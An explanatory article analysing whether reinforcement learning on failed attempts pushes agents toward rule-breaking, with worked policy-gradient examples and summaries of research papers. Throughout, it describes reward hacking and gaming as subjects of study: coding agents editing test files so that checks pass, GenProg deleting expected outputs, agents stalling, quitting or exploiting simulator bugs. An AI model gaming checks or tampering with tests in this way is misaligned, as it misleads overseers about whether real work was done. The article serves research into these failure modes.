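# Learning from losing attempts: can reinforcement learning drift toward rule-breaking?

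## What is a losing attempt, and what counts as breaking a rule?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a computer terminal), receives numerical scores for what happens, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that beat the best human Go players and, more recently, to train large language models in mathematics and programming. Most attempts fail early in training, and on a hard task they may keep failing for a long time. These failures also shape the agent. If an agent keeps losing while following the rules, and training makes whatever it did when it lost less likely, it might drift toward breaking the rules. Whether this happens depends on exactly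 how training changes the agent after a loss and on what we mean by a rule.

### Losing at Pong

Lecture slides from the University of Colorado, which draw on a 2016 blog post by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, use the example of Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The agent is a small neural network. Its input is the difference between the current screen image and the previous one, which carries information about the ball's motion. Its output is a probability for moving the paddle up and a probability for moving it down. This rule for choosing actions is the agent's *policy*.

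A *trajectory*, or attempt, is one complete game, including all its situations, actions and rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, notes that trajectories are also called "episodes" or "rollouts". A *reward* is a number the agent receives during an attempt, and the attempt's *return* is the sum of its rewards. Suppose a win gives a reward of +1, a loss gives −1, and there are no other rewards.

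Suppose the agent plays 100 games of 200 decisions each, winning 12 and losing 88. The simplest way to learn from this is to make all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and all 17,600 decisions from the lost games less likely. Many of those 17,600 decisions were good. If the agent returns the ball well nine times and misses the tenth, the update makes all ten strokes less likely, because the final score doesn't show which stroke was the mistake. The method still works, given enough games, because good strokes occur more often in games that the agent wins.

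How strongly each game changes the agent usually depends on how the game's score compares with a baseline, such as the agent's average. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, an agent with 12 wins and 88 losses averages −0.76. A win is then 1.76 above the baseline and a loss 0.24 below it. These differences are called *advantages*, and at this stage a single win changes the agent about seven times as strongly as a single loss. Once the agent wins 88 games in 100, a win has an advantage of 0.24 and a loss has one of −1.76, even though the reward for losing is still −1.

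More exactly, the advantage belongs to an action in a situation. It measures how much better the agent can expect to do by taking that action than by drawing one at random from its policy, if it follows the policy from then on. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the policy-gradient rule in this form:

∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, J is the agent's expected return, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s at step t. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage A multiplies this term, so the parameters move in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative. The sum runs over the steps of an attempt, and E is an average over attempts, estimated in practice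 from a finite sample. The update therefore makes attempts above the baseline more likely and attempts below it less likely.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, shows that the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so it is not a hidden penalty for mediocre play. The probabilities of all available actions must sum to one, so raising some means lowering others. As a result, the ∇ log π terms, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action, sum to zero, and they still do when all are multiplied by the same baseline. The baseline does reduce the noise from one batch of games to the next. In any particular batch, it also determines which attempts get pushed up and which get pushed down.

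"Losing" can mean ending in failure or scoring below the agent's other attempts. The two usually go together, but when the reward counts points, an attempt can fail and still score better than usual. For example, if an agent that normally loses 21–3 loses a game 21–19, it has failed with a positive advantage.

### When a program marks the answer

For a language model, an attempt is often one prompt and one response, though it can also be a long session of running commands and reading the results. Earlier practice was to score attempts with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, replaced the reward model with an automatic check and introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for this method. The check might test whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.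 A correct response earns a fixed positive amount and any other response earns zero.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead scores correct responses +1 and incorrect ones −1. Without a baseline, this scheme penalises errors, while scoring them 0 ignores them, because a reward of zero multiplies the update by zero. With a baseline, the difference largely disappears. If 12 answers in 100 are correct and the scores are 1 and 0, the average is 0.12, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.88 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.12, exactly half the Pong figures. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and compares them, also divides by the spread of the scores, which makes the advantages identical under the two schemes. So a model rewarded only for success can still learn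 from failure, because training pushes it away from wrong answers. If every answer in a group fails, however, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

Code can pass an automatic check without doing what its user wanted. A compiler establishes only that code compiles, and a test suite establishes only that code gives the expected output on the cases in the suite. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore claims far too much when it says that automatic checking "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking" because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. GenProg, an early program for repairing software automatically, once passed a test by deleting the file of expected outputs that the test compared its results against. The test was deterministic, but passing it did not show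 whether the bug had been fixed.

### Four kinds of rule

The simulator enforces some rules. The Pong paddle cannot leave the screen, whatever the network outputs, so no training can teach the agent to break that limit. But simulators have bugs, and agents find them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that had to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The robot fully obeyed the simulated physics, but the designer was wrong about what the physics allowed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories from researchers, separates cases of this type, in which a system gets around the intended constraints of its environment, from cases in which it games the training signal.

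Other rules exist as penalties in the reward. A household robot might lose points for breaking a mug, and the learning algorithm treats that penalty like any other part of the reward. If a quick, clumsy run earns 1 point and loses 0.3 for the mug, while a careful run earns 0.5, the clumsy run has the higher return (0.7) and the update favours it. Even if the designer meant that the robot should never break a mug, this reward encourages breaking one whenever doing so gains more points than the penalty removes.

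A rule can also appear in the instructions, as when a prompt tells a coding agent not to edit the test files. A well-trained model will often follow the rule, but the rule is not automatically part of the reward. Unless the scoring detects the edit, an attempt that passes by editing the tests gets the same reward as one that passes without editing them.

Finally, a task implies some rules that nobody writes down, such as that a bug fix should fix the bug. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

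Rule-breaking means crossing a limit that the reward penalises, the instructions state or the task plainly implies. Using a simulator bug counts as rule-breaking only if it also crosses one of those limits.

The same act can be legitimate in one setting and break a rule in another. Suppose a bug in Pong lets a ball hit with the corner of the paddle pass through the opponent's paddle. In an open contest between Pong programs, where anything the game permits is allowed, this is an excellent shot and the other entrants should learn it. If the instructions forbid corner shots, the same shot is cheating, even though it earns the same reward. The shot can also break a rule that nobody has written down. If engineers are using Pong to develop a controller for a real table-tennis robot, a shot that depends on balls passing through solid objects is plainly not part of the task.

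Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that whether an exploit counts as a fault depends on the purpose. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find high rewards would welcome one, but someone who wants the Lego blocks stacked would not. They contrast the flipped block with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that the move "broke all of the conventions of Go" because players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Those conventions were about good play, and the rules of Go permitted the move. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones. That seems right when the task only implies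 a limit, but too pessimistic when someone has written the limit down.

### The boat that did not race

An exploit is a way to score well that the designers did not intend. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, is using an exploit instead of doing the intended task. The standard example comes from OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, in which an agent plays the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track,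 but scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the result as a failure of reward shaping. Reward shaping gives an agent partial rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form, and here they made circling a better policy than racing.

The boat-racing case is a poor model for learning from failure, although it is often used to illustrate what can go wrong in training. The boat wasn't losing, since it was scoring better than anyone, and it broke no stated rule, since nothing in the game prohibited circling in a lagoon. The agent was rewarded for the wrong thing and learned to do it. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, where a competent agent pursues the wrong goal in new situations. If anything, the losing attempts were the ones that raced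 as intended. Once circling had become common, a run that simply finished the race would have scored below the baseline, so the policy-gradient rule would have made such runs less likely.

### Drift, and cheating within one attempt

*Drift* is a rise in the probability of rule-breaking over successive training updates. It is easy to confuse with a change in behavior that requires no training. For example, a coding agent might try three times to repair a program, see the tests fail each time, and then edit the tests. It apparently cheated because it had failed, but its policy was the same throughout. In the formula, the situation s changed because it now included a record of three failures, while the parameters θ stayed the same. The policy already gave some probability to tampering in a situation like that.

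Drift is a change in θ. Observing it requires comparing an earlier and a later version of the agent in the same situations. A transcript of one session in which the agent tampers after repeated failure cannot establish drift. Training might make such tampering more likely, which would be drift, but showing this would also require comparing versions.

"Learning from losses" can mean several things. Training can *penalise* a losing attempt, using a negative advantage to make it less likely. (Some papers call this "negative reinforcement", a term that in psychology means strengthening a behaviour by taking away something unpleasant.) The penalty may unlearn the behaviour or only suppress it where the penalty applied. Training can also *rank* attempts. Lambert describes methods that adjust a model directly from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, so a losing attempt counts only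 in comparison with the other response. Finally, training can *imitate* parts of a losing attempt, such as the sound opening moves of a lost game. Something similar can happen in rejection sampling, where a scoring model filters a batch of responses and the language model learns to reproduce the ones that pass. If the filter keeps the best of each batch and the whole batch is bad, the model copies failures. An exploit inside a losing attempt would therefore become less likely under a penalty, could be preferred in a ranking if the other response was worse, and might be copied under imitation.

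## When a losing attempt is penalised, what becomes more likely?

The probabilities of all the available actions sum to one, so when a penalty lowers the probability of one action, the combined probability of the others rises by the same amount. A losing attempt shows only what to do less often, so the added probability can go to actions that the agent did not try in that attempt.

### One penalty, three strategies

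Suppose a coding agent can respond to a failing program by patching the faulty function, rewriting the whole module, or editing the tests so that they pass. Only editing the tests is an exploit. The policy gives patching a probability of 0.80, rewriting 0.15 and editing the tests 0.05. The agent patches the function, the tests still fail, and training penalises the attempt.

A language model does not store such probabilities directly. It computes a score for each option v, called a logit and written z_v, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

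π_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Let p be the probability of the penalised option. If its own logit rises slightly, p grows at the rate p(1 − p). If the logit of another option v rises, p shrinks at the rate p·π_v. To make p smaller, training moves every logit the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the step size η:

- penalised option: Δz = −η · p(1 − p)
- every other option v: Δz_v = +η · p · π_v

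Zhu, Xia and colleagues derive these formulas in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* for a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. The table uses them for a choice between whole strategies, with a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training but makes the effect visible. The last column shows what would have happened if the agent had instead tried the rewrite and failed.

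| Strategy | Before | Logit change when the patch fails | After a failed patch | After a failed rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the function | 0.800 | −0.16 | 0.755 | 0.832 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.150 | +0.12 | 0.187 | 0.122 |
| Edit the tests | 0.050 | +0.04 | 0.058 | 0.046 |

After the failed patch is penalised, the agent is about 15 per cent more likely than before to use the exploit, editing the tests, although it did not try this and nothing rewarded it. Rewriting, the honest alternative, becomes about 25 per cent more likely. The exploit therefore becomes less likely relative to rewriting, which was 3 times as likely as editing the tests before the penalty and is 3.25 times as likely afterwards.

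A failed rewrite instead makes the exploit less likely, because the exploit's logit rises only a little while the logit for patching rises much more. For small steps, an option that wasn't penalised gains probability when its probability plus that of the penalised option exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.665 here. The exploit and the patch total 0.85, so a failed patch makes the exploit more likely, but the exploit and the rewrite total only 0.20. An exploit therefore tends to gain probability when the agent's most common approach fails, and to lose it when an uncommon one does.

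The policy-gradient rule Lambert gives uses the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor p from both formulas. This makes the steps larger but doesn't change their direction.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for a policy that concentrates its probability on a few dominant options. When training penalises one of them, most of the probability it loses goes to the other dominant options. *AGPO* (2026) describes penalties as a form of pruning, which works only if the model's prior knowledge is good enough for it to reach correct answers by elimination. A penalty makes a failed action less likely but doesn't specify a replacement, so what the agent does instead depends on its existing habits. If its next most likely action is honest, most of the gain in probability goes to that action.

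### Training on wrong answers alone

Those habits can be good enough, at least for mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model already specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of a standard collection called MATH. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked them. In one version of the experiment, the researchers discarded every correct answer and trained the model only by penalising the wrong ones.

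The researchers then measured Pass@k, the share of test problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 on the MATH test set rose from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent. Two standard algorithms that learn from both right and wrong answers reached 76.3 and 76.6, and a version that rewarded correct answers and ignored wrong ones reached 74.1.

Pass@256 measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training that only penalised wrong answers left it unchanged at 96.9 per cent. Training that only rewarded right answers lowered it to 91.2 per cent, because the model favoured solutions it had already found and became less likely to produce others. On AIME 2025, a harder set of competition problems, penalties alone raised Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, from 6.1 to 10.0 per cent and Pass@256 from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent.

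This is good evidence that a model can often learn from failure without drifting toward something worse. But the untrained model could already solve 96.9 per cent of the MATH problems when given 256 tries, so correct solutions were already among its plausible alternatives. When training made a wrong answer less likely, there was usually a correct one that could become more likely instead.

The result also depends on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. On a mathematical model from the same Qwen2.5 family, penalties alone improved the training reward, though less than training on both correct and incorrect answers. On a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, penalties alone made performance worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, the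 reward fluctuated without steady progress and the model eventually produced garbled characters, which are neither honest work nor an exploit. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from the most likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common.

### What the checker never marks wrong

Zhu and colleagues point out two features of the formulas that limit the damage. First, a penalty barely affects an option that the model is nearly certain to choose. With a step size of 1, the logit falls by only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5, so ordinary grammar inside a wrong answer is fairly safe. Second, training on wrong answers to a problem stops once the model no longer gets that problem wrong, because there are no wrong samples left to produce an update.

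In practice this protection is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they trained with penalties alone for hundreds of updates. Adding a reward for correct answers, at a tenth of the usual weight, avoided the decline. This version, Weighted-REINFORCE, reached 76.6 on Pass@1 and 96.7 on Pass@256.

The stopping property also depends on the checker, because an attempt counts as wrong only if the checker rejects it. If the checker accepts edited tests, training never penalises an attempt that edits them. The updates stop when the model no longer produces anything the checker rejects, which can happen because the model solves the problems or because it has learned to get past the checker.

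Penalising one failed attempt can make the exploit more or less likely, so whether the agent drifts toward it depends on the average update over many attempts. Suppose that patching and rewriting always fail, that the checker accepts edited tests, and that training uses only the failures. With a step size of 1 and each penalty weighted by how often the agent uses that strategy, the average policy-gradient update raises the probability of editing the tests from 0.050 to 0.054. If training continues this way, the updates approach zero only when the agent edits the tests almost every time.

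If the checker also rejects the edited tests, every strategy scores −1 and the average update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The agent drifts toward the exploit because honest failures lose probability while the exploit does not, so repeated honest failure alone would not cause the drift. Whether catching the exploit some of the time is enough to prevent the drift depends on how often honest work succeeds.

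The problem could be worse on tasks where the agent nearly always fails. Group-relative scoring wastes batches in which every answer is marked wrong, so *Know What You Know* (2026) proposes giving each answer in them a negative advantage, adjusted for how uncertain the model was. An exploit that the checker accepts would escape these extra penalties, because it can never be in such a batch. Any correct answer that the model failed to sample would also escape them.

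### When right and wrong answers share steps

In the three-strategy example, penalising one option raises the logits of all the others. But a solution to a mathematics problem may be hundreds of tokens long, all produced by the same network, and a wrong solution can share many steps with a right one. Penalising the wrong solution can therefore make the right one less likely too.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this on small language models. For each question they sampled eight answers, kept the question only if some were right and some wrong, and made a single training update. They recorded how much the probability of the correct answers changed, then reset the model before the next question. Many correct answers gained very little, and in one of the three models a significant portion became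 less likely. When they removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the gains were usually much larger. When training on a question hardly raises the probability of its correct answers, or even lowers it, they call the effect *lazy likelihood displacement*.

In one of the study's examples, the task was to count the odd primes below 30. The answer is 9. One response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the odd ones and answered 8. The update penalises the correct list along with the mistake, just as it penalises the good strokes in a lost game of Pong, even though a correct response needs that list too. In this study, the correct answers that gained least in likelihood were those whose counterparts were marked wrong despite being nearly right, or right but in the wrong format.

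Removing all penalties is a poor solution. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it lowered the average score over five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8 per cent. Deng and colleagues instead estimate, for each token in a wrong answer, how much penalising it would lower the probability of correct answers. They do this by comparing the network's internal representations and prediction errors at that token with those in the correct answers. Training then reduces the penalty on the tokens whose penalties would lower that probability most. This raised the average to 41.9 per cent on the same model, and from 33.9 to 36.3 per cent on a model with 3 billion parameters.

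The effect might matter for rule-breaking because an honest repair that fails shares many steps with one that works, such as reading the code, running the tests and locating the fault. Editing the tests needs fewer of those steps, so penalties on honest failures could also hold back honest successes while having little effect on the exploit. Deng and colleagues did not test anything like this, but their results give some reason to expect a modest effect where honest work often succeeds. Ordinary training more than doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 19.1 per cent, even with the indiscriminate penalties.

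Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) refine the repair further in *ResRL*. They argue that methods which give more weight to penalties, such as Weighted-REINFORCE, make the interference worse. Their method represents the tokens of correct answers as a region in the network's internal space. It penalises a token from a wrong answer less if the token lies close to that region and more if it lies far outside. On Qwen3-4B, the method's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 57.0 per cent, compared with 52.1 for Weighted-REINFORCE and 53.1 for ordinary group-relative training. The paper's reported improvement of 9.4 per cent over Weighted-REINFORCE is relative; the difference is 4.9 percentage points.

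The method also did well on tasks in which an agent acts over many steps. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the agent succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, against 74.8 per cent for group-relative training, though Lin and colleagues took the comparison figures from another paper. Their theory is weaker than these results. It links displacement to the similarity of the internal representations and the similarity of the error signals, but the method estimates only the first. The method is useful for deciding which steps to spare from a penalty, but it does not guarantee that a penalty will fall only on mistakes.

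### Longer and more varied attempts

A language model ends each answer by producing a special end marker. This marker is a token like any other, so penalising a wrong answer also makes the model less likely to stop at that point. The model becomes more likely to carry on, perhaps by checking its calculation again.

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested whether penalising losing attempts makes models explore more. They trained a language model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. One version used ordinary group-relative training, and another removed the penalties by setting all negative advantages to zero. With penalties, the model wrote longer answers, made more attempts within each answer and tried more distinct equations over training. Without them, answer length and the number of attempts levelled off, performance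 was worse, and the model's choices became much less varied.

How much penalties helped depended on whether the model could recognise a correct answer. In Countdown, checking an equation is easier than finding one, so another attempt is useful. When multiplying long numbers, the model was poor at checking its own work, and penalties helped far less.

Setlur and colleagues also prove a result about entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. If the agent's most likely action is wrong, an update with penalties raises the entropy with a probability at least as high as that action's own. This happens to the coding agent, whose entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.69 after the failed patch because its most likely strategy loses probability to the other two.

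A toy agent illustrates the result. It can either stop or take one of 100 actions, only one of which earns a reward. At first it usually stopped too soon. Penalties made stopping less likely, and the average attempt grew from 15 actions to 45. Once the agent was finding the rewarded action often enough, training quickly concentrated on that action and attempts became shorter again. Without penalties, the agent did not improve.

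In Countdown this extra searching is harmless, since the only way to satisfy the checker is to find a correct equation. A coding agent that searches more widely might find a better repair, or it might discover that it can edit the tests. If the checker accepts the edit, the positive advantage will raise the probability of the exploit far more than the earlier penalties did. Penalties could then contribute to rule-breaking mainly by making the agent try something it would otherwise rarely try.

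### One exploit across many tasks

None of these papers measured rule-breaking. Zhu, Deng, Setlur and Lin, each with colleagues, measured outcomes such as accuracy, length and diversity, mostly on problems with a known right answer, so any claim about forbidden actions is an inference from the mechanism. Tang and colleagues did notice one case of reward hacking, but it appeared when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on its correct answers, with no penalty for failures. The model learned to guess answers directly instead of reasoning step by step.

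Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, come closer to the question, in a deliberately tiny setting. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the checker accepted the right product and one particular wrong answer. In some runs every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, while in others several problems or all 64 shared the same one. The number of errors the checker would accept was the same in every run.

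This experiment qualifies the claim that training never penalises an accepted exploit. If the checker accepts "17" on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, the rejections make "17" less likely even on the problem where it would pass, because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Before training, about 13 per cent of the answers that passed were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems shared the same one, the average was 16 per cent, and true accuracy was 84 per cent instead of 97.

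The figure for the shared answer is unstable, as the ten runs behind it ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, with a median slightly below the starting level. With triple the step size, however, all ten runs ended with more accepted errors than they began with. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference. This supports their explanation that shared parameters carry the penalties from one problem to another.

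In their analysis, training makes a wrong answer more likely on problems where it is accepted and less likely on problems where it is rejected. The net effect is an increase, roughly, when the share of the answer's probability that falls on problems where it is accepted is larger than the model's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so the same error can become more common early on and less common later. This approximation relies on simplifying assumptions that their own networks violate.

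If the mechanism carries over to coding agents, editing the tests should be more likely to spread when most training tasks fail to detect it than when only a few do. The choice of which checker faults to repair would also matter. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs removed the same number of accepted errors, but the model's true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points between them. Li and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the mistakes the model already repeats across many problems.

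## How can a losing attempt itself be rewarded?

When training penalises a losing attempt, it makes that attempt less likely and other behaviour more likely. But a loss can also have a positive advantage, like the 21–19 defeat at Pong, and training then makes the losing behaviour more likely. Whether this happens depends on how training compares attempts, how much the reward penalises giving up, and how training divides credit among the steps of an attempt. Some methods also use failures as examples to learn from, including whatever behaviour those failures contain.

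### The best of a bad group

Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRL*, give the formula that group relative policy optimisation uses to compare a group of attempts. The advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score, μ is the group's mean score, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

Suppose an agent plays a combat game in which a defeat scores −1 and a match unfinished when time runs out scores −0.6. In eight matches, the agent fights and loses seven, then stalls in the eighth by running away from its opponent until time runs out. The mean score is −0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.132. The stalled match is 0.35 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.35 / 0.132, or about +2.65. Each defeat is 0.05 below the mean and has an advantage of about −0.38.

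If the agent had scored 1 in the eighth match and 0 in the other seven, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. When a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend only on how many attempts received each one, so a stall worth −0.99 would also have an advantage of +2.65. Without the division, the −0.6 stall would have an advantage of 0.35, and a score of 1 among zeros would have an advantage of 0.875. The preference for stalling comes from the scores themselves, since −0.6 is better than −1, but the division makes the agent learn from a slightly less bad loss as strongly as from a clear success.

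The table shows what happens as stalls or wins become more common, with a win scoring +1.

| Results of eight matches | Advantage of a defeat | Advantage of a stall | Advantage of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 defeats, 1 stall | −0.38 | +2.65 | – |
| 4 defeats, 4 stalls | −1.00 | +1.00 | – |
| 1 defeat, 7 stalls | −2.65 | +0.38 | – |
| 8 stalls | – | 0 | – |
| 6 defeats, 1 stall, 1 win | −0.46 | +0.15 | +2.59 |
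| 5 defeats, 1 stall, 2 wins | −0.65 | −0.18 | +1.71 |

As stalling spreads, each stall receives a smaller advantage, but training pushes harder against each match in which the agent still fights. Once all eight matches end in a stall, every advantage is zero, so training does nothing to restore the fighting it removed.

A single win among the eight nearly cancels the stall's advantage, and a second win makes it negative. Stalling therefore gains most on tasks the agent almost never wins. An agent that wins 5 per cent of its matches will have no wins in about two out of three groups.

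The scores must also allow for partial success. When a checker gives only 1 or 0, all failures score the same, so a failed attempt is not rewarded for being slightly better than the others.

Many tasks give partial credit. Suppose a coding agent's score is the share of 20 tests that its program passes. Seven attempted repairs crash and pass none. The eighth catches every error and returns an empty list, which is the expected output in two tests. It scores 0.1 and has an advantage of +2.65, although it repairs nothing. This program breaks the implied rule that a bug fix should fix the bug, whereas stalling in a game may be legal.

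### When giving up costs less than trying

Designers often penalize an agent for every step so that it will finish quickly. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step, for at most 100 steps. Reaching the exit takes 40 steps and earns 50 points, so a successful run returns +10. A run that never finds the exit returns −100. The robot can also end the attempt immediately by driving into a pit, which loses it 10 points.

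The best policy is to go to the exit, but an untrained robot doesn't know the way. If it finds the exit with probability q and otherwise wanders until time runs out, trying has an expected return of 10q − 100(1 − q). This beats the pit's −10 only when q exceeds 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Until the robot is that reliable, driving into the pit has the higher expected return, and a robot that always does so gets no practice at finding the exit. The designer could raise the pit's penalty above 100, but only after noticing that the robot can use the pit to avoid the larger penalty for running out of time.

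*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version of this result for an idealised agent that already knows how its environment works and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Death ends all further rewards, so it has an implied value of zero. The agent therefore takes an action that leads to certain death if one is available and all rewards are negative, but avoids certain death if rewards are never negative. Adding 1 to every reward, so that rewards run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 0, changes death from the best possible outcome to the worst. The paper suggests that designers could use this effect as a tripwire that leads an agent to shut itself down if it becomes intelligent enough to threaten people.

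Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step lowers the total by 40 points for a 40-step attempt and by 100 for a 100-step attempt, so it can change which attempt is best. This differs from subtracting a baseline, which lowers every attempt's total by the same amount, however long it lasts, and leaves the average update unchanged, as shown earlier.

A programming error can create the same incentive. Many programs for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations, wrongly give the end of an attempt a value of zero. If the program has inferred negative rewards for all other situations, ending the attempt looks better than continuing. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks, includes a three-state environment that exposes this bias. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the attempt. Every step earns −1 in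 one version and +1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending early does well in the first version and badly in the second, so testing only the first would not reveal the bias.

The best-known example of freezing a game to avoid losing comes from outside reinforcement learning. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy published a program that played Nintendo games. It learned an objective from a recording of a person playing, by picking out values in the console's memory that tended to rise, and then searched ahead for button presses that would raise them further. It played Tetris badly, and just before the falling blocks piled up to the top and ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. The case shows that pausing can be the best available move under a flawed objective, but it isn't an example of drift, because the program wasn't trained on its own losses.

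Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned through reinforcement learning to avoid the intended contest. In one experiment, teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground, which had no boundary in early versions. The hiders moved first. They learned to grab a wall and run backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

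In another experiment, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards rose as expected, but when the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their own units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that this no longer happened.

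The hiders and the StarCraft agents were collecting the reward for winning, so neither was quitting to escape a penalty. These cases show that agents trained with reinforcement learning can find ways to avoid playing when doing so earns reward. It is reasonable to infer that an agent in the maze would also find the pit, since the pit is much easier to find than the edge of StarCraft's control area.

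Positive rewards can cause the opposite problem. In a different version of the StarCraft task, agents earned rewards for damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that slowly regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave shielded enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. Killing the enemy would have ended the rewards, much as finishing the race would have for the boat in CoastRunners, so an unfinished battle can have a higher return than a win.

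### One score for every step

In group-relative training, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Suppose a coding agent repairs a program correctly but also edits a test file it was told to leave alone. The tests pass, and training makes both the repair and the forbidden edit more likely. If an attempt obeys every instruction but fails because of one mistake, training makes the steps that followed instructions less likely along with the mistake. The *credit assignment problem* is working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result.

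Poor credit assignment doesn't by itself push an agent toward breaking rules. If a forbidden edit to the tests has no effect on the score, the updates that favour it and the updates that oppose it cancel on average, though not necessarily within a single group. For example, if two attempts out of eight succeed, and one of the two contains the group's only forbidden edit, that edit receives an advantage of +1.73. Training steadily pushes the agent toward the edit only if editing the tests raises the expected score.

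An agent can still develop a bad habit of editing tests by chance. When its repair is correct, the tests pass whether or not it also edits them, so training reinforces whichever it happens to do. If editing becomes common this way, an automatic check that ignores the edits will not discourage it.

A penalty can be just as imprecise. If the checker detects the edit to the tests and fails the whole attempt, the correct repair receives the same negative advantage as the edit. Training can separate the repair from the edit only by comparing this attempt with others in which the agent makes the repair and leaves the tests alone.

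The problem is severe when a necessary action is also dangerous. In the game Pommerman, players place bombs to clear a path and kill opponents, and a player who doesn't get away from its own bomb dies in the flames. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) calculates that an agent moving at random on a typical starting board has about a 40 per cent chance of killing itself after placing one bomb. In a narrow corridor, with five possible moves at each of nine steps, only one of nearly two million sequences is safe. The paper concludes that these deaths can delay an agent's learning to use bombs, or even prevent it.

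*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that must place eight bombs to reach its enemies, which is not unusual. If each bomb carries a 40 per cent risk of killing the agent, it has about a 98 per cent chance of killing itself along the way. If it survives, it still receives no positive reward until all its opponents are dead. Almost every early attempt that uses bombs is therefore a loss, although using them is within the rules and necessary. An agent could learn from this to place no bombs, which would keep it alive longer but leave it with little chance of winning.

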